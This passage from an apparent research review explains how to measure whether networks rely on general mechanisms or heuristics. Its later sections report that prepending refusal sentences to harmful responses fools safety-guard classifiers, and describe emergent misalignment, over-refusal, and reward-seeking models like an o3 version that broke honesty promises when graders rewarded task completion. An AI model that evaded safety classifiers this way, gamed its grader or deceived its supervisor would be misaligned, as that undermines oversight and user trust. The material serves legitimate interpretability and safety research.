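Equalizing credit raised all three ratios, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. But the three measures gave different results for the same network. After ordinary training, the layer had the equivalent of about 154, 88 or 108 equally used neurons. A measure based only on outgoing weights can mislead, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights can change the measure without changing the network's answers. Including the neuron's activity avoids this problem.

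Both kinds of network appeared to use the Clock algorithm. When the researchers fitted its formula to the logits on training sums, the fitted formula alone gave the correct answer to every held-out sum. Adding the Pizza's formula explained at most 0.12% more of the variation in the logits. However, the Clock formula explained only 57% of that variation after ordinary training and 42% after equalization. The remaining variation differed considerably between networks with different starting weights, so there is little evidence that they all share a second mechanism, though there could still be one that takes a different form in each network.

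The ratio can fall while the general mechanism's share rises. It was at least 0.997 when the networks first fitted the training sums, and had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time they reached 95% on the test. A researcher who used the ratio to measure the general mechanism's share would have concluded that the networks were losing that mechanism as they learned to add.

The number of neurons that survive pruning is also a poor measure of how much of a network follows a mechanism. In wider networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, the researchers removed neurons while test accuracy stayed at 95%. A search that tested the effect of each removal left 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 after equalization. Removing neurons in order of weight size, starting with the smallest, left an average of 143 after ordinary training and 1,692 after equalization. The number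 left depended on both the training method and the pruning method, even though the networks used the same algorithm.

### Ablating each group

To measure how the contribution divides between two mechanisms, a researcher can ablate each group of units separately and then both together. The effect E of an ablation is the amount by which it lowers the right answer's margin. The *interaction* is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain:

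**interaction = E(both) − E(general) − E(heuristic)**

On a conflict input in the 100-unit example, the margin is 60 − 35 = 25. Ablating the general units lowers it to −35, an effect of 60. Ablating the heuristic units raises it to 60, an effect of −35. Ablating both brings it to 0, an effect of 25. The interaction is 25 − 60 + 35 = 0, so the contributions add up, and the general mechanism's share is 60 / (60 + 35), or 63%.

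The result is less clear if one group can partly replace the other. Suppose the margin on an agreement input is 10 with all units in place, 8 without the general units, 9 without the heuristic units and 2 without either. The separate effects are 2 and 1, but the joint effect is 8, so the interaction is 5. The general units contribute 2 when the heuristic units are present and 7 when the heuristic units are removed, so they account for 25% or 88% of the joint effect, depending on which group is removed first. Reporting both percentages is more informative than averaging them.

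Accuracy would not change in this example, because the margin stays above zero throughout. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the general problem. When either of two parallel parts is enough, removing one at a time reveals neither, but restoring one at a time to a damaged network reveals both. When every part is necessary, only removal reveals them.

Opposing contributions can also produce shares above 100%. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-studied task for the language model GPT-2 small as its test case. The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified a group of 26 attention heads responsible for this. Ablating those heads lowered Mary's margin over John by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only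 3.68. The 26 heads would therefore account for about 128% of the total effect. The share exceeds 100% because ablating the remaining heads as well reduced the damage on balance, which a single percentage doesn't show.

The same paper shows that even the effect of a single head includes interactions. Researchers can measure this effect by inserting the head's activity from a different prompt into the normal run, or by inserting its normal activity into the run on the different prompt. The two results would match if contributions added up. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two results was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed in a single word, but 0.51 on the Mary task, where the prompts were less similar. On the Mary task in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. It is therefore safer to compare inputs that differ only in the cue or only in the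 property that determines the right answer.

### When the remaining units compensate

In the Mary example, some of the interaction comes from heads that become more important when others are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating the three main heads that copy the name lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Earlier research had found eight backup heads for the same job. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

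Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant unit in every single-unit measurement of the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with the main heads in place and again with the main heads ablated, and rank the heads by how much their effect increases. This increase includes a head's interactions with every combination of main heads, so they don't have to test each combination separately.

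The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method needs a known set of main heads. Someone studying partial adoption could start with the units they have assigned to the general mechanism, then look for others that matter more once those are removed.

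Compensation also varies with depth. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compared each layer's direct effect with how much later layers changed when that layer was ablated. The two were closely related only in the middle of the network. Very late layers have few layers after them to compensate, while ablating early layers has large effects, almost entirely through later layers.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a reason not to worry too much about compensation. Researchers often only want to know which components are important, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even if compensation hides part of their effect. But this is little help in estimating each mechanism's share of the network, which depends on the size of each effect.

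*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent compensation is already present before the ablation. The researchers studied four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two core neurons in each that strongly supported the right verdict. Many later units opposed this verdict in the normal model, and opposed it less when the researchers weakened the core neurons' signal. Of 81 later units, 52 responded against the core signal in this way and 16 responded with it. Within the normal range of activity, the responses were roughly linear.

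Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the margin and causes later units to subtract 4. Ablating the neuron lowers the margin by 6 without any backup switching on, because the later units no longer subtract 4. The neuron's direct contribution is 10 and its total effect is 6, so a researcher who reports a share has to state which one the share is based on.

Dormant backups and constant opposition are compatible explanations. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be completely dormant, but they don't prove that the backups in GPT-2 are. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 on the Mary task. Seven followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence covers only one task, with a one-word answer.

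Their paper also explains why the replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the information about which statement the model read. Setting it to 4 makes the neuron indicate "false". Setting it to 0 moves it much further toward "false" than any false statement would, and the model may react strongly to such an unusual value. Replacing the activity with its average over many inputs comes close to 5 overall, but the average can be far from the midpoint for any particular pair of statements.

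*Grokking Can Be Steered* gives an example of this problem. With one training method, 20 to 50 neurons became active on every input and added the same amount to every logit, which didn't change which answer was highest. Setting these neurons to zero appeared to have a large effect, but replacing their activity with its average changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Such neurons also distorted the participation ratio weighted by activity, which rose from 0.41 to 0.88 when the researchers excluded them and the constant part of the other neurons' activity.

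The share of an effect credited to a set of neurons also depends on what counts as the total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to their values on the opposite statement, the margin fell by 53% to 57%, and they conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the effect. Replacing the entire internal state in this way would reverse the verdict, a fall of 200%, and the core neurons account for 26% to 28% of that total.

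### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

Ablation can show how strongly a group of units affects the answer. To learn what those units represent, researchers can use interchange interventions, which run the network on a *base* input but set part of its internal state to the value it has on a *source* input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of these interventions after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same answer.

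Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one part of its state holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7. If the researcher is right, replacing that part of the state in the base run with its value from the source run should change the answer from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20. If the network gives any other answer, the exchange counts as a failure.

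A network can behave perfectly and still fail some exchanges. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This happens only when both inputs are true, so the network is always right. The proposed algorithm stores p in h₁ and q in h₂. Suppose the base input is p = 1, q = 1, the source input is p = 1, q = 0, and the source's h₁ replaces the base's. Since p is the same in both, the algorithm still outputs "true". But h₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which lowers the total to exactly 1, so the network outputs "false".

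Six of the 32 possible exchanges fail in this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%. One more training step, designed to correct such failures, raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers. The failures came from a slight mixing of p and q in each unit, not from a second mechanism. An accuracy below 100% therefore does not by itself show that a network has only partly adopted a mechanism.

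This accuracy also doesn't equal the share of inputs on which the algorithm describes the network. Suppose an algorithm describes a network perfectly on 70% of inputs, and an exchange succeeds only if both the base and the source are among them. The accuracy will be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Another network could have the same accuracy because exchanges fail about half the time on every kind of input.

### Assigning inputs to algorithms

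*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) models a network by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. The *combined causal model* first checks which group an input belongs to and then applies that group's algorithm. Inputs on which no proposed algorithm describes the network well go to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps.

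They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The model got every sum right. They then used interchange interventions to test whether each layer represented a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total. They looked for each quantity in up to 256 directions of the layer's internal state, using a linear search, which avoids the extreme flexibility Sutter and colleagues warn about.

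The model represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no algorithm with an intermediate step accurately described the model's computation on every input. Algorithms that added the first two numbers first fitted better than those that started with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

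To assign the inputs at layer 7, the researchers took these steps:

1. Draw a graph for each proposed algorithm, with one point per input. Connect two inputs with a weight of 1 if exchanges between them succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one direction, and 0 if they fail in both.
2. In each graph, start with the inputs that have the strongest connections and add others for as long as the average weight within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
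3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs from all the graphs, and repeat.
4. Assign any inputs left over to the trivial algorithm.

The paper calls the average weight within the groups *faithfulness* and the fraction of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm *strength*. Lowering the threshold allows larger groups, which raises strength and lowers faithfulness. With thresholds of 0.9 or higher, combinations of algorithms covered more of the addition inputs than any single algorithm did, but at 0.8 the difference disappeared.

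A second experiment used 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". At a threshold of 1, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. At 0.8, every algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, so rival descriptions could each have a share of 100%. Researchers should therefore report shares at several thresholds.

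The order of assignment also affects the shares, because an input that two algorithms both describe well goes to the one with the larger group. This could inflate the share of the more common mechanism, so it would be better to report such inputs separately. The search is not exhaustive and may miss the largest possible group.

All the proposed algorithms in these results give the right answer and mostly describe different stages of one calculation, so the results are not an example of partial adoption. To compare a heuristic with a general mechanism, a researcher would need an algorithm for each. In the network that sorts cows from camels, one algorithm would use the hump and the other the grass. Swapping the part that represents grass should change the answer only on inputs where the grass algorithm applies.

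Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, extended this approach by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the position of its clause, using the fact-lookup task of Gur-Arieh and colleagues with ten clauses in each prompt. Only 24% of input pairs passed exchanges in both directions, but the method found a group in which nearly all pairs did. Most inputs in this group asked about one of the first three clauses or the last one, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by checking each position. Among new inputs that a classifier assigned to this group from the model's internal features, 98% of exchanges succeeded.

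In another of their experiments, they found from an intermediate score that a hypothesis was incomplete. A small model had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", and one part of its state seemed to represent the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. That part actually represented C, so the hypothesis worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false and the answer was therefore the same as C.

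Li and colleagues use only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not affect the analysis. Measuring partial adoption requires keeping the wrong answers too, because excluding them would remove the conflict inputs on which the heuristic determines the output and greatly overstate the general mechanism's share.

Researchers can measure the share of inputs more simply by using exchanges for which each mechanism predicts a different answer, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for three mechanisms. Researchers can then count how often the network gives each predicted answer and how often it gives none of them. An answer that no mechanism predicted may still come from a known mechanism that is imprecise, as the positional mechanism is in the middle of long lists.

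### Choosing a measure

Each measure suits a different question and requires different knowledge.

| Measure | Question it answers | What the researcher needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units | How many units follow each rule? | Both rules, a score for each unit and a definition of unused units |
| Participation ratio | Do a few units or many carry the computation? | The weights, plus typical inputs for the versions that use activity or removal |
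| Share of contribution | How close is the balance between the mechanisms? | A set of units for each mechanism, matched inputs and a replacement value |
| Share of inputs | On which inputs does each mechanism decide the answer? | An algorithm for each mechanism, and where the network represents its steps |

Someone who wants to remove a heuristic needs to know which units follow it, which makes scoring units the place to start. The share of contribution is more useful for predicting whether a change in conditions could reverse the answers. In the 100-unit example, it shows that the general mechanism loses its advantage once its activity falls below 35/60, or 58%, of normal. The share of inputs gives the error rate to expect on conflict inputs under current conditions. If the heuristic predicts a specific wrong answer, a behavioral test can estimate this share without access to the units.

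None of these methods can identify a heuristic that nobody has thought of, but they can provide evidence that one exists, because its units may match neither known rule and its inputs may fit neither algorithm. Ablating both known groups of units at once is a more direct check. If the network still answers well above chance, other units must be producing the answers, unless the ablation has activated a backup. In the earlier example of a network with an unknown heuristic, half of the total contribution would remain after this ablation.

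## Narrow and general mechanisms behind safety behaviors

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they train separate classifiers to catch harmful text that gets through. Either kind of model could respond to the harm itself, to wording that often accompanies harm, or to both. Nobody can write down the general mechanism exactly, so most of the evidence comes from changing the wording while keeping the harm the same, and less of it comes from examining the model's internals.

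### Classifiers that treat a refusal as a sign of safety

A safety guard is a language model that reads a user's prompt and another model's response, then labels the response harmful or unharmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such guards rely on the heuristic that a response containing a refusal is harmless.

The heuristic comes from the way developers collect training data. They often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful", as are 2,294 of the other responses. A rule that classifies refusals as harmless and all other responses as harmful is therefore right 89% of the time, about as often as the cue in the main experiments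 of Qiu and colleagues.

The only exceptions to this rule are harmless responses that do not refuse. The dataset contains no harmful refusals, so nothing in it would correct a guard that classifies every refusal as harmless. In a second dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

To create the missing kind of input, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses from a standard test set and added a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of each. The rest of the response stayed the same, so the correct label was still "harmful". They tried three refusal sentences on each response and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris."

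The table shows failures as a percentage of all harmful responses in the test. The last two columns cover a later experiment in which the team switched off some of each guard's units.

| Guard | Refusal added | Control added | Refusal added, some units off | Units switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72 | 0.71 | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71 | 4.98 | 11.70 | 2.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96 | 5.67 | 8.51 | 4.3 |
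| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09 | 4.61 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38 | 4.26 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87 | 4.96 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57 | 5.28 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93 | 3.55 | not tested | not tested |

WildGuard initially labeled only 67% of the harmful responses correctly, so the refusal sentences overturned more than half of its correct labels. The rest stayed correct whichever of the three sentences was used. A guard that relied only on refusals would have gotten nearly all of them wrong, so WildGuard probably also responds to the harmful content.

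The first three guards in the table were trained on the two audited datasets, and the two Nemotron guards on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing. Refusal sentences affected the Nemotron guards barely more than control sentences did. This fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut, but the guards also differ in size and in the models they started from. Training the same model on each kind of data separately would be a stronger test.

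The cue is more abstract than a keyword. Adding "fulfill your request" to the start of a response never changed WildGuard's label, and adding "I cannot" changed it in 4.63% of cases. The full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" changed it in 21.35%, and adding an apology raised the figure to 37.72%. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to how clearly the text expresses a refusal, which is a fairly sophisticated heuristic but still the wrong rule.

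The guard's harm label also does not simply depend on whether it classifies the whole response as a refusal. WildGuard labels refusals separately, and when a refusal sentence changed its harm label, the refusal label changed too in only 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%.

### The units behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then searched for units that carry the shortcut. They kept each guard's weights fixed and gave every attention head and neuron a switch, which gradient descent set to on or off. The first goal was for the guard to answer as the original did on a sample of ordinary refusals and non-refusals when using only the "on" units. The second was for it to reproduce the mistakes that refusal sentences had caused when using only the "off" units. A penalty kept the number of "off" units small. For the two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning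 before they answer, the first goal also included correct answers to responses with an added refusal.

These goals closely resemble the definition of partial adoption. Ablating the "off" units reduced the average failure rate of the seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44%. For five of the guards, the search had never used a correct answer to a response with an added refusal, so it had not directly trained this improvement. The search had used only refusals at the start of a response, but failures also became less common when the refusal came in the middle or at the end. The guards still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

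This is the best evidence in this area for separate units, but it covers only half of the definition. The published results describe the guard that remains but do not show how well the "off" units alone reproduce the heuristic on new inputs.

Some of the improvement may also come from the guards labeling more responses harmful in general. A guard that labeled everything harmful would have a failure rate of zero, because no added sentence could change its answer. The published scores imply that when the smaller Llama Guard labeled a response harmful, it was right 70% of the time before the change and 56% afterward. For WildGuard, the figure fell from 87% to 81%. WildGuard's shift could hardly explain the drop in its failure rate from 37.72% to 2.85%, but the larger shift in the smaller Llama Guard could explain part of that guard's improvement. Repeating the control sentences on the altered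 guards would help separate the two effects.

The last column of the table is the closest any study discussed here comes to giving the share of units involved in a safety behavior, but its values depend on the search settings, so they aren't estimates of that share. In WildGuard, a weaker penalty put 10.4% of the units in the "off" group and a stronger one put 7.4% there, with similar results. When the search could switch off only attention heads, it switched off 11% of them, and the failure rate fell only to 16.01%. When it could switch off only neurons, it switched off 15.4% of them and the failures disappeared, but the guard then recognized just 30% of harmful responses.

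The remaining units do not all belong to the general mechanism either, since most may do work that any language model needs, such as processing grammar.

### Harm and alarming words

A model that answers users directly could have a similar weakness. If it judges requests by their wording, it would refuse to answer "How do I kill a process on my computer?", which is harmless but contains an alarming word, and it would help someone secretly read a neighbor's email if the request used mild words.

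Over-refusal tests check for the first of these mistakes. *XSTest*, by Röttger and colleagues, is a well-known example. It contains safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe questions for comparison. Such tests vary harm and wording separately, but they measure only behavior.

Developers often report only overall rates of refusal and compliance. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates are not enough to determine why Beam turns down some harmless requests. It might react to alarming words, or it might require very little evidence of harm before it refuses. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would compare how Beam responds to harmless requests in alarming words and to the same requests in ordinary words.

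It is hard to change a request's wording without changing its meaning. Tasawong and colleagues studied keyword bias in safety guards by adding words associated with harmful or harmless prompts. Feng and colleagues later pointed out that such words can change what the prompt asks for, or give the guard real evidence about it. Putting a short refusal in front of an unchanged harmful response largely avoids this problem.

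*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions and that researchers can change either one independently, according to a summary by Feng and colleagues. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and two directions can use exactly the same neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is h + r and another's is h − r, where h stands for harmfulness and r for refusal. Adding the two activities gives 2h, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2r. Removing either neuron would make it impossible to tell h and r apart.

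The result is therefore evidence that harm and refusal are represented along different directions, though the two may share units. A refusal is also not a reliable sign that the model has represented the request as harmful, since a change along the refusal direction can alter whether the model refuses without altering how it represents harm. Testing whether the harm direction tracks actual harm or alarming wording would require requests that vary the two separately.

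### Narrow and general misalignment

In the cases so far, a model may learn something narrower than its developers intended, but fine-tuning can also teach it something much broader. When researchers train a chat model on harmful examples from one area, such as bad medical advice, it often starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict it.

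A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could learn to give bad answers only to medical questions, or to give bad answers to everything. Both rules fit the training examples, but they differ on non-medical questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) examines why models tend to learn the general rule. Comparing the two first required producing a model that had learned only the narrow one.

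Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned was surprisingly difficult. In early experiments, training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. After good advice on other topics was added to the training data, the model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When the bad examples were rare enough to prevent broad misalignment completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

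The team succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

**loss on bad medical advice + β · KL divergence from the original model on other topics**

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's next-word probabilities differ from the original model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

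A model trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, so it could pass a behavioral test. But when the researchers multiplied the changes that training had made to the model by a larger factor, it became broadly misaligned. The model had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to affect the answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the changes no longer caused broad misalignment.

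The researchers trained narrow and general versions in three ways. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal state at one layer. The other two were low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. They then compared the versions on three points:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to the model to do so. This is close to the sense in which Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient.
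- **Stability.** They mixed each solution x with random noise y at right angles to it, using the formula √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y. As ε increased, the loss always rose faster for the narrow solution.
- **Return to the general solution.** They trained models to the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters changed to the general solution.

The third result suggests that, unlike the partial states Ersoy and Wiesner describe, the narrow solution has no high barrier keeping a model in it. After the team added the penalty, a model that had learned the general solution eventually learned the narrow one. Which solution lasts therefore depends on the developer's choice of loss.

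The general solution fits the medical examples better, which is strange because both solutions give bad advice on them. One possible explanation, which the team had not tested at the time, is that the narrow solution has to recognize that a question is medical, and its loss is large when it fails to. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% that it fails to recognize as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.94, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.24.

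One objection is that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so such failures should be rare. Alternatively, a change in overall manner may be easier to learn than one that depends on the topic. The paper also reports that the general direction has more influence on the model on text like its pretraining data, so the model may already have had an efficient way to represent misalignment before fine-tuning.

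The narrow and general steering vectors add different numbers to the same internal state, so they are different directions in the same units. Different fine-tuned models also converged on the same direction for general misalignment, which could make it useful for monitoring. But the experiments did not identify separate sets of neurons for the narrow and general behaviors, and most of the experiments compared separate models, each trained toward one solution. The weakly penalized model comes closer to a mixture of the two, because it had a general tendency that its answers did not reveal.

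### When the general mechanism is the unwanted one

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever earns a high score from a grader, usually an automated program or another model. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

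Reward-seeking is a general mechanism for scoring well in training, since it tracks what determines the score, but it is only a heuristic for doing what the developers want, because it relies on the grader's opinion, which usually matches the right answer.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code only to pass the tests, but refrains because it expects the grader to notice. This model is reward-seeking but does not reward-hack, and its behavior looks as it should. Conversely, a simple game-playing program can exploit a flaw in its scoring without representing a grader at all.

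Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader. A "belief" is information that the model acts on as if it were true. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the grader's preferences as facts. They didn't put these preferences in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognize this as a test and choose the answer they predict the evaluator will prefer.

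The first documents described the preferences of only one party. This failed even on models that the team had trained to please a particular party, because behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would follow the law, and adopted the style.

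The solution was to set two parties against each other, in these steps:

1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use double quotes.

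If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of double quotes in the first and second copy, the measure of reward-seeking is

**ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))**

A positive value means that the model's behavior fits the grader's preferences over users'. The logarithms make rare and common features easier to compare, since a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The full study used three coding features and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. In a check on three models with known targets, the method correctly identified whose preferences each had learned to satisfy on short programming tasks.

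Højmark and colleagues then applied it to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the model had just become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

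Another experiment gave the model a more serious choice. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often with no documents as it did with documents saying that the grader rewarded completing the task. It became honest mainly when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. In both sets of documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A test that used only the documents saying that honesty was rewarded would have shown the model keeping its promises 91% of the time.

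The method also detected the effect of training a model to cheat. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader cause the differences in behavior, but not which units are responsible. An intermediate score could come from a model that follows the grader only on some tasks or from one that follows it moderately on all of them. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. For example, a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

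Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from inside a model, taken from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. Researchers found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This again points to directions in the model's internal state, but it does not establish that separate units carry them.

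The o3 result may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model measurably more reward-seeking.

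### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

One way to explain the difference between models is to ask what makes a behavior more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

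A crude calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a habit that works only there or with reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Each time a strategy succeeds, training multiplies its weight, and the model chooses between strategies in proportion to their weights. If the training is spread evenly over k environments, each habit benefits from only 1/k of it, while reward-seeking benefits from all of it. With T as the total amount of training and r as the initial weight of reward-seeking relative to a habit, the ratio at the end is

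**r · e^(T(1 − 1/k))**

Let reward-seeking start out a thousand times weaker than each habit, so that r = 0.001, and let T = 10.

| Number of environments | Weight of reward-seeking relative to a habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 |

Every row has the same amount of training. With one environment, reward-seeking becomes no more likely relative to the habit, but with four it becomes the more likely of the two. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

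The calculation assumes that what the model learns about reward in one environment carries over fully to the others. If it carries over only in part, the advantage is smaller. But thinking about reward might also help a model discover new ways to score well, which would increase the advantage during training. The calculation also doesn't show how many units take part in each strategy.

Reward-seeking works in every environment, and so does trying to do what the developers want, as long as the grader rewards it. Variety should therefore weaken narrow habits, but it gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to replace them. The balance between the two general strategies depends on how strong each is at the start and on the cases where the grader makes a mistake, since reward-seeking scores higher in those cases.

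This makes reward-seeking harder to remove than the heuristics in earlier examples. A developer can discourage a classifier from relying on grass by adding pictures of cows on beaches to the training data, because the heuristic then gives wrong answers. No new environment will make a model that correctly predicts its grader give wrong answers in training, because the grader determines which answers count as right. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about broader training. Better graders would remove some of the advantage of reward-seeking, but a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers would then score equally well, so training would not favor either.

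## What a test result supports saying about a safety behavior

Testers may find that a model refused 99% of the harmful requests in a test, and its developer may then write that the model refuses harmful requests. The result describes a set of answers, but the claim describes the model. Anyone who infers the claim from the result relies on four premises:

1. The test contained conflict inputs.
2. The model passed them because of a mechanism that tracks the property that matters for safety, such as whether a request is harmful.
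3. The same mechanism decides the model's answers in ordinary use.
4. The mechanism survives further training and compression.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, can be only about 66% confident that all four hold. If a premise fails, the claim may still be true, but the test is not a good reason to believe it.

### From a pass to a behavior

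A simplified model shows how the premises can fail. Its general mechanism adds 6 to a total if a request is harmful and subtracts 6 if it is harmless. Its heuristic adds 4 if the request contains alarming words and subtracts 4 otherwise. The model refuses whenever the total is above zero. The last column shows the effect of halving the general mechanism's contribution.

| Request | Normal total | General mechanism halved |
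|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | +10, refuses | +7, refuses |
| Harmful, mild words | +2, refuses | −1, complies |
| Harmless, alarming words | −2, complies | +1, refuses |
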